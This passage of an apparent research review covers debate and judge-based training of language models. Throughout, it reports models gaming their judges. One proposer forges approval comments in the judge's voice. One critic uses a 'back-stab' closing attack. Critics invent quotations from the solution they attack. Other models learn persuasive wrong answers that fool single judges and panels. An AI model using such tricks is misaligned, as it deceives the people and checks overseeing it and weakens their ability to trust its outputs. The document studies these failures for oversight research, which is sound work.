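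Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60% and its Brier score stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the starting model's, stayed almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters were similarly unstable. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50% even though it could read the story.

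The prover barely changed during training, so the measurements don't support the paper's abstract, which describes agents that converge to degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou themselves say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, yet they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its likely causes. Their eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. If a model cannot break a claim into relevant parts, the estimator has little to learn from, and the reward becomes too noisy to teach the prover much. This would happen whether or not the protocol's incentives were sound. The study shows that correct incentives are not enough to get training started, but testing whether training finds the honest equilibrium requires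 debaters that already have some skill at the game and room to improve.

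## How do trained debaters exploit a model judge?

Because training rewards whatever persuades the judge, the judge's biases shape what debaters learn. In 2026, two research groups trained debaters on mathematics problems and examined the transcripts to see which weaknesses the debaters had found in the judges.

### A proposer that wrote its own verdict

In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, the lone proposer learned to add comments to its solutions as if the judge had written them, or Bob, the prompt's name for the critic. About 90% of its solutions included these fake comments by 30% through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge often gave high rewards to wrong answers written this way.

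In one transcript, a boss delivers nine letters in numerical order during the day, placing each on top of a pile, and a secretary types from the top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives just after lunch and is typed first, so it counted only which of the first seven letters could remain and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it late in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be missing from it. Adding up these *k* + 2 possibilities over all 128 subsets of the first seven letters gives 704.

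After reaching 128, the proposer wrote a list in which Bob confirms every step and "can't find flaws", followed by an explanation in the judge's voice that approves the logic. The real judge agreed that the reasoning was sound, even though it wrote in its evaluation that the secretary typed letter 9 last, which contradicts the proposer's account.

Kenton and colleagues did not see this behaviour when they trained the proposer with a critic, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. They don't explain the difference. Invented approval may persuade the judge less when a real objection follows it.

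### A critic that condemns everything

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic learned to exploit the judge. In that experiment, copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, debated the harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared a two-turn debate, in which the proposer gives a solution and the critic responds, with a four-turn debate that adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a closing speech from the critic. They also trained two lone proposers, one against the judge and one with the answer key as the reward. They call the first setup consultancy, although the proposer chose its own answer.

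The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate finished above consultancy and below training on the answer key. When a copy of the Qwen model judged, the four runs were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start.

In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. The proposer's answers kept improving throughout.

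The transcripts show that the rejections came about because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or short of a proof. In four-turn debates, the critic often began by saying that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in its closing speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers call this the "back-stab" strategy. It presumably helps the critic because the proposer has no criticism to answer in its rebuttal.

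The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weak. The published accuracy curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompt. They did not do a run with a frozen critic or test the effect of a note in the debaters' prompts about seeking truth. They present the experiment as an illustration and do not claim that either method is better. The evidence for the critic's behaviour is stronger, because the behaviour appears directly in the transcripts and the same decline occurred with both judges.

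### Rewarded for rejection, and speaking last

According to the paper on the Qwen experiment, two features of the game are to blame. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, not for being honest, and it speaks last in both protocols.

The first feature matters most when the proposer is usually right. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, which they think is why the other group limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are right. A critic that exposes every error and concedes the rest wins 10 debates, and it can win more only by getting right solutions rejected. If it attacks all 100 solutions, and the judge also accepts a fifth of its attacks on the right ones, it wins another 18, for a total of 28.

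Speaking last does not seem to help a debater until it learns to use the position. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' debates between untrained debaters. The critics had never been rewarded for a rejection, so nothing had trained them to save an attack for the end.

In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to reading the solution before it writes. The critic can tailor its attack to that solution, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. Giving the proposer a final rebuttal would take away the critic's last word but not this advantage. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome the advantage because they want to train a proposer that has to be overwhelmingly convincing from the start.

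Their own two-turn debates also had both features, but the judge's performance held up much longer. The problems were harder, so the critic had more real errors to find. The judge could reason at length, and they kept the critiques short. The incentives explain why a critic tries to exploit the judge, but its success also depends on these other conditions.

The Qwen study proposes two changes to the rules. The critic could receive a large penalty if the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, or both sides could submit their final statements simultaneously. The study leaves open whether these changes would make the game robust or whether subtler tricks would replace the old ones. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues allowed debates to end in a draw, but the results were no better than with a lone proposer.

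### Bluffing before a weaker judge

Critics also changed their methods to suit the judge. Against the standard judge, the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which persuaded the judge. It also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

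In one debate, the problem was to find the values of *x* for which three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The proposer correctly found *x* = 64 and *x* = 1/4. The critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself by treating a first term of zero as a special case. The judge reworked the algebra, checked both values and the special case, and rejected the objection.

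The weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and had to respond in fewer than 50 words, was much easier to mislead. In two-turn debates, the critic mostly bluffed, routinely inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. It put these accusations in bold type and capitals. Nearly all of its valid objections were about copying mistakes.

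The invented quotations misled the judge even though it had the solution and could have checked them against it. Its standard instructions told it to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, but these didn't prevent the error either. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the judges that debate failed to help also often neglected to check arguments, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did, according to the researchers' post.

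When a rebuttal gave the proposer the last word, the proposer also started using bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Even with both sides exaggerating, the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal, when only the critic exaggerated. Its verdicts also stayed reliable for longer. This may be because a proposer can easily point out that it never wrote a quotation the critic attributes to it.

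### Why the answers can still improve

A proposer can learn mathematics from a judge that rejects more and more correct solutions because training depends on how a solution's reward compares with the rewards of other solutions to the same problem. In the Qwen experiment, the training program ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted the proposer's average reward from its reward in each debate. Training then made solutions with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

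Suppose six of the eight solutions are right. The judge accepts a right solution with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.6. The critic then learns an attack that lowers every solution's probability of acceptance by 0.4.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right solution | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Reward for a wrong solution | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average reward of the eight | 0.825 | 0.425 |
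| Right solution compared with the average | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Wrong solution compared with the average | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| Judge accuracy | 77.5% | 57.5% |

The judge is now right only slightly more often than a coin toss, but on average the proposer still gets exactly the same push towards right solutions, because the attack's effect cancels out when the average is subtracted. Judge accuracy falls because most of the solutions are right, so the mistaken rejections the attack causes outnumber the mistaken acceptances it prevents. If half the solutions had been right, the two would have balanced and accuracy would not have changed.

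Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this kind of training mathematically. Their key quantity is

*J* = (share of right solutions accepted) − (share of wrong solutions accepted),

which is 0.3 in both columns of the table. In their model, accuracy rises whenever *J* is above zero, stays still when it is zero and falls when it is negative. As long as *J* remains positive, mistakes by the judge slow learning down without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

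### When improvement stops

The cancellation fails if the critic becomes too successful, because a reward cannot fall below zero. Suppose the judge gives one verdict per solution and accepts only 2% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones. *J* is still positive, but if six solutions in a group of eight are right, the judge has an 87% chance of rejecting all eight. The proposer then gets no training signal from that group.

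It also fails if the attack works better on right solutions than on wrong ones. In the example above, if the attack lowered the reward for right solutions by 0.5 and for wrong ones by only 0.1, right solutions would earn 0.4 and wrong ones 0.5, so training would favour the wrong ones. A careful solution that spells out every step might lose more reward than a short one because it gives the critic more to attack. A judge's overall accuracy could hide this reversal. A judge that accepts most answers to easy problems and rejects most answers to hard ones will look fairly accurate across the whole set, even if it cannot distinguish right from wrong among eight attempts at the same problem.

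The type of error matters as well as the number. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming tasks and reversed 10% of the test results. The model's best score was 0.900 with correct results, 0.891 when results were reversed for a whole group of solutions at once, and 0.864 when they were reversed for individual solutions. These comparisons rest on only a few runs each. More importantly, the program chose new errors each time, so the model had no consistent weakness to exploit. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model's predictions of their results, the best score was 0.871 when a large model made the predictions and 0.704 when a small one did, in one run each.

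A consistent weakness in the judge can reverse learning even if few solutions exploit it at first. In another invented example, 60% of a proposer's solutions are right, 38% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong but written persuasively. The judge accepts 90% of the right solutions, 30% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive wrong ones, and these rates stay fixed.

Rad and colleagues describe training as a form of natural selection, in which a type of solution becomes more common if its reward is above average. In the simplest equations for such selection, a type's share after time *t* is proportional to its starting share multiplied by e^(*rt*), where *r* is its reward. This formula gives the following results, with time in arbitrary units.

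| Time | Right solutions | Persuasive wrong solutions | Share of wrong solutions accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 8 | 95% | 5% | 89% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 71% | 29% | 95% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | 95% | 0.94 |

At first the proposer mostly replaces its ordinary mistakes with right answers. Once few ordinary mistakes remain, the small advantage of the persuasive style determines how the proposer changes. Accuracy peaks around the point where the judge accepts wrong solutions as often as right ones (*J* = 0), but the average reward rises throughout. The lone proposer in the mathematics runs followed roughly the same course.

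On this account, the final model is harmed more when the proposer exploits the judge than when the critic does. A critic that attacks every answer equally can ruin the judge's accuracy while leaving the proposer's learning largely intact, whereas a proposer that learns to give persuasive wrong answers changes the answers that people will use after training.

### What the word limit costs

A critic can still do serious harm if nothing restrains it. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic came to dominate the debates by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured. They report in their post that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This suggests that the judge was also favouring the wrong solutions among the few it still accepted, since lost learning signals alone would explain why the proposer stopped improving but not why its accuracy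 fell.

The researchers therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew the further a response ran over. The limit did not apply to private reasoning or the proposer's solution. Training progressed similarly at all three limits and reached similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

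A developer could notice the original failure without an answer key, because the critic would win nearly every debate. It is harder to know what the limit prevents the critic from explaining. Kenton and colleagues warn that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain clearly, and that a judge might miss the error if the critic has to leave out the explanation. In the competition problems, one mistake was often enough to show that an answer was wrong, and the critic could describe it in a few sentences.

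They conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The word limit worked on these problems by removing the advantage of length, but it left the critic's incentive unchanged. A short critique could still include an invented quotation when the judge was weakened.

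## Would a stronger judge, a human judge or a panel resist exploitation?

Besides limiting the debaters' words, a developer could change the judge. A more capable model might be harder to fool, a person might have different weaknesses, and several judges might correct one another's mistakes. There is little evidence from debate training on whether these changes help. In the Qwen experiment, the stronger judge's verdicts also got worse, though more slowly than the weaker judge's. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a single model against a judge, or showed judges debates between models that had no debate training.

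### A more capable judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied the judge and kept the task and training method the same. Wang used plain RLAIF, with no critic, to train Qwen models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A frozen judge read each solution and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the final answer was correct, and the reward rose with its preference for "yes". The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

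In 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose more than 0.04 above its starting point, which could be noise. Yet the judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this. When Wang used the answer key as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judges had been limiting its progress. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so we can't attribute its lack of progress to the judges alone.

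The results for the smaller model, which began at 33% accuracy, show how much a better judge can help. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
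| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge resisted exploitation better. But even the best judge in the table ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers, about three times its original rate. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers. A better predictor was how often a judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one before training. The higher this figure, the less the training degraded the judge, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations.

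The best judge missed a simple addition error in one of the answers it accepted. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The judge gave the answer a score of 0.82.

Nearly all of these judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so judge hacking doesn't require a judge weaker than the model. Wang also compared the effect of a judge's own ability with that of its lead over the model. A judge with 7 billion parameters, about five times the size of the larger model, took about 90 training steps to accept half of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. A judge with 3 billion parameters, six times the size of the smaller model, took only about 26. This suggests that a judge's own ability matters more than its lead, but twelve combinations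 are too few to separate the two explanations reliably.

These judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and a judge that had added up the pictures would have caught the mistake. More capable judges that do reason still tend to err by accepting wrong answers, which is worse for training than rejecting right ones. In the untrained debates of Elasky and colleagues, the strongest judges rejected fewer than 5% of right answers whenever they could read the debaters' messages, and most of their errors were wrong answers they accepted.

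A developer could also keep training the judge as the other models improve. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tests this in a more thorough version of the 2018 image experiment. With a frozen judge, consultancy led to worse choices as the consultant became more capable, while debate held steady. With trained judges, consultancy did about as well as debate, so an opponent may matter mostly when the judge cannot learn. But training a judge to recognise its mistakes requires an answer key.

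### The gap between approval and accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each GSM8K problem and judged them without seeing the answer key. Direct preference optimisation then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. There was no opponent or debate, although Zhou calls the method self-play. The model also had to answer with almost no reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and produced many wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly accept.

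Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted (its pass rate) rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. Rewarding answers for the judge's approval therefore widened the gap, although the small gain with the key suggests that training this short could not have taught the model much with either reward.

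The size of the gap follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Let *A* be the model's accuracy, *F* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts (its false-positive rate) and *M* the share of right answers it rejects. The accepted answers consist of right ones, which make up *A*(1 − *M*) of the total, and wrong ones, which make up (1 − *A*)*F*. The pass rate is therefore

*P* = *A*(1 − *M*) + (1 − *A*)*F*,

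and subtracting *A* from both sides gives

*P* − *A* = (1 − *A*)*F* − *AM*.

Before training, *A* was 0.209, *F* was 0.651 and *M* was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51. Training barely changed *A* but raised *F* to 0.906 in the run with the smallest shift. Over three runs the gap averaged 0.735. It could not have grown much further, because *F* cannot exceed 1 and *AM* cannot be negative, so the gap is at most 1 − *A*, or about 0.80 here.

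The gap has less room to grow when the model is usually right, so it can be small even if the judge misses most mistakes. When Zhou let the model reason before answering a variant of the same problems, the model started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 0.086, but the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted a larger share of the model's wrong answers after it, up from 57% to 77% for a Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters. Wang found less transfer. Wrong answers that had fooled a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters hardly ever fooled a Llama judge that would otherwise have rejected them, and those that had fooled the Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion did so only some of the time. How well a learned trick works on other judges probably depends on the judge used in training.

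### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to work out the answer itself and reject the solution if in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. The same judge accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. It could see the model's answer in both cases.

The difference is surprising because both prompts ask for an independent solution. Zhou attributes it to anchoring on the displayed answer. A judge that has not committed to an answer of its own can let the displayed one shape its working, and then find that the two agree. To check this, Zhou compared the false-positive rate with the highest rate an independent judge could have.

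Suppose a judge solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match. It will then accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If it solves a share *s* of these problems correctly, it makes some mistake on the remaining 1 − *s*, so

*F* ≤ 1 − *s*.

This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7% if it solved each problem independently and compared answers. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers cannot be doing this, even if its written working suggests that it is. The 1.2% rate is well below the limit because two solvers who both get a problem wrong seldom reach the same wrong number.

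The remedy also worked during training. Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and rewarded the model only when the two answers matched. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The new reward prevented judge hacking but did not improve the model's accuracy in mathematics. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, the ordinary reward led to judge hacking in three of five runs, while the new one prevented it in all three of its runs.

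The judge must be able to solve the problems itself, which is a serious restriction when the aim is to supervise a model that knows more than its judge. The model in the main experiment was wrong 80% of the time only because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning. On programming problems, where Zhou used best-of-N instead of training, answering first helped 8-billion-parameter judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own programs were wrong.

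The answers must also be easy to match. Two whole numbers are either the same or different, and there are many possible wrong numbers, so two wrong answers need not match. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the right answer is yes and the model says no, a judge that gets the question wrong also says no and accepts the mistake. The false-positive rate is then exactly 1 − *s*.

Even the comparison is difficult for an essay on whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, because two good essays could reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or different conclusions through equally careful reasoning. If the judge compares only the conclusions, it rewards essays for sharing its opinion. If it compares the arguments, it must decide which differences matter, and persuasive writing can influence that decision too. Zhou suggests that judges might instead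 commit to a scoring rubric or a set of tests before reading the answer, but has not tried this.

### People as judges

The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments could not have answered most of the questions before the debates. The 507 participants judged claims about ten developments in science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded early research into them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three short turns each and without any debate training. The judges had no hidden text to rely on, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the wider topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

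People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy made no significant difference to accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Better arguments may not explain all of the gain from debate, because a debate that only unsettled people's opinions would also have moved accuracy from 41.3% towards the 50% expected from guessing. But when Carro and colleagues included people who later discussed the question in groups, individual accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which is harder to explain by guessing.

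Debate had a mixed effect on model judges. Among those given no beliefs in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so the debate could add little. This makes the comparison with people less informative, since people began with much less knowledge and had more to gain.

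Human judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Among those who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate, 74% were right. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but the debaters might then learn to make judges confident. The experiments did not test this, because no debater trained against a human judge.

### Rhetoric that helps either side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested how far deliberate manipulation could sway human judges (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 participants each judged one debate. They knew the case only from the debaters' accounts and earned a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

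In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- repeating an early framing of the case so that it coloured later evidence;
- using fallacies such as false dilemmas;
- adding technical jargon;
- writing at greater length.

The manipulated side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Its opponent's speeches were the same as in an ordinary debate about the story, so any change in the verdicts should come from the technique.

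On average, manipulation shifted readers' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment does not show which ones work.

A typical attempt at manipulation may have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. But these techniques came from prompting, and training could find more effective ones. In self-play, both copies of the model would also learn them. The advantages might then cancel out, or the judge might overlook the evidence. No debate in the experiment had both sides manipulating.

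Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, and they voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a manipulation may protect people from it. But people answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict, and they may be quicker to call a side biased once they have voted against it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This difference is larger than the effect of manipulation, but each story had a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which may just have been harder. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest using checklists to direct judges' attention to the evidence, as some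 researchers have proposed for courts.

### Juries and shared mistakes

A theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives a mathematical reason to expect several judges to do better than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest jury theorem. It applies when a question has two possible answers, each juror is right more than half the time, and the jurors make their mistakes independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and becomes more reliable as the jury grows. If three such jurors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

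Carro and colleagues tested juries with the same debates about science and technology. They grouped individual human verdicts and counted them as votes. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Most of this gain came from the debate, since individuals in the same pool were already right 61.3% of the time afterwards and voting added only about 4 points. Discussion added nothing for people who had already read the debate.

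Panels of models gained less. No voting method significantly improved their accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the case as a panel, they tended to adopt the majority view, whether or not it was right. In panels of three, a judge who was alone in having the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree made its verdicts worse.

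Different models can also share mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten juries of three small models on questions with known answers. The best jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the strongest judges mostly failed on the same items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated another judge's confident error in 82 of 83 cases, though such close agreement may also mean that some of the reference labels were wrong. Neither comparison involved debate or a model trained to fool the judges.

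Training made the model's wrong answers more likely to get past a panel of judges. Zhou showed wrong answers from before and after training to a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training. After training, it accepted 65% on average over three runs, and 55% in the run with the smallest increase. A majority vote would be no safer, because it accepts every answer that a unanimous panel accepts, and others too.

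Before training, the individual judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 24%, but the panel accepted 44% because their mistakes overlapped. After training, the individual rates were 91%, 57% and 92%, and judges with independent errors would all have accepted 47%. Removing the overlap would then have lowered the panel's rate by only 8 points, because most of its failure came from the weakness of each judge.

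Using the panel's verdict as the reward made exploitation worse. In a separate set of runs, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, with no improvement in accuracy. Acceptance by a larger Qwen judge not used in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%. Training against three judges at once seems to have taught the model errors that persuade judges in general.

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, describes how the same thing could happen in debates before human juries. Debaters can steer an argument towards the points on which a judge makes systematic errors. A jury helps if its members make different errors, but if they share a bias, voting can amplify it. If debaters find a kind of question on which each juror is right only 30% of the time, the majority vote of three jurors is right about 22% of the time, and that of seven jurors about 13%,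 even if the jurors err independently. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't help here, because it assumes that each juror is right more than half the time, and training leads debaters to the questions on which that assumption is false.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) treats systematic human errors as a weak point of debate. It discusses how the debate rules could partly protect against them, depending on when the protocol consults people, how it trains judges and whether it allows counterarguments.

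More varied jurors may also help. When Carro and colleagues let panels of seven models from different developers discuss a debate, the panels' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell slightly. But the varied panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. The debaters were also untrained, so they had not been optimized to exploit mistakes that all seven jurors would make.

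## Do skills learned in debate training carry over to other tasks?

Zhou found that unfamiliar judges also accepted a trained model's wrong answers. This is an example of transfer, in which something learned in one setting works in another. Debate training could transfer to a new judge, to a new task with an answer key, or to a task without one. A developer who wants help with philosophical questions needs the third kind of transfer, but there is less evidence for each kind than for the one before it.

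### New judges and new questions

The skills that carry over to new judges seem to be mainly skills of persuasion. The debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues kept their ranking when judged by GPT-4o, which they had never trained against. To explain why convincing errors also carry over, Zhou compares self-play to a generator of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to exploit a model's errors, and argues that judges without an answer key share the blind spot it finds. Winning before a new judge is therefore an improvement only if the judge also becomes more accurate.

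*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* tested whether skills learned in debate carry over to new questions. Its method, DebateQD, evolves the prompts that tell debaters how to argue, without changing the model's weights. It starts with 35 prompts, five for each of seven styles, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Debaters using these prompts argue for opposing answers to QuALITY questions. In each of 20 generations, the method drops the lower-rated half of the prompts in each style and has a model write variants of the rest.

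The experiment compared two ways of rating the prompts. Both use the Elo formula, in which a player rated *R* beats an opponent rated *R*′ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*′ − *R*)/400)).

When the aim was persuasion, two prompts competed, and a prompt's rating rose if the judge chose its side. When the aim was truth, two prompts played as a team against the question, which had its own difficulty rating. The team won if the judge chose the right answer, so only the truth ratings required an answer key.

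On new questions, prompts selected for persuasion did as well as or better than prompts selected for truth, with models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The gap between results on training questions and new questions was up to 13.94% smaller for the persuasion prompts. Competing to persuade a judge therefore does not necessarily generalise worse than cooperating to inform it.

But the training sets contained between 3 and 100 questions, and selecting for correct answers on so few can easily favour prompts that happen to suit those questions. The two conditions also differed in more than their aim, since one had opponents and the other had teammates. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, deceptive prompts overtook the rational ones in the last two generations, so a longer run might have ended differently. The new questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so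 the experiment did not test transfer to another task.

### Cooperative debate, tested on other subjects

All the judged-debate training experiments described so far tested their models on new questions of the same kind as those used in training. Other groups have trained models through debate on one subject and tested them on others, but their debaters cooperated and were rewarded for matching the answer key or agreeing with each other.

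*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), which rewards a model for correct answers. SDRL samples eight solutions to a mathematics problem from one model. In its more successful version, it picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model then reads both, criticises the points on which they conflict, and answers again. Each answer, whether given before or after the debate, earns +1 if correct and −1 if wrong.

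SDRL raised the average mathematics accuracy of models answering alone by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, compared with the same kind of training without debates. The tests used three Qwen models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The mathematics-trained models then took four multiple-choice tests on other subjects. With a majority vote among five copies, models trained with SDRL averaged 73.6% and those given ordinary training averaged 71.9%. Most of this gain came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired replies in which people marked the one they preferred. SDRL scored 49.5% on this test and ordinary training 43.7%, but guessing between two replies would score about 50%. On the other three tests, which covered common sense, everyday situations and medicine, the average gain was only 0.3 points.

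The one open-ended test was summarising news articles. Its score, ROUGE, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, so even this test relied on a kind of answer key. On the single-word version of the score, first drafts from the SDRL model scored 36.0, against 35.8 for ordinary training. Two rounds of debate lowered the scores to 32.9 and 32.8. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the gains will carry over to open-ended writing. They think such writing may need debate training closer to the task.

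*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model without an answer key. Several models debate a question until they agree. If they run out of rounds first, a majority vote decides the answer. A single model then trains on the result, with a reward of 2 points for giving the group's answer, 0.5 for using the right format and up to 0.5 for being brief.

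The researchers trained six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. After training, the models' accuracy was an average of 5.1 points higher on GSM-Plus, a harder set of similar problems. (The paper's text gives 5.8, but the six results it lists average 5.1.) Average gains were smaller on subjects further from math. They were 2.5 points on the harder of two science tests, 1.7 points on the easier one, and 1.7 points on a test of common sense. The smallest model lost 2.2 points on the common-sense test.

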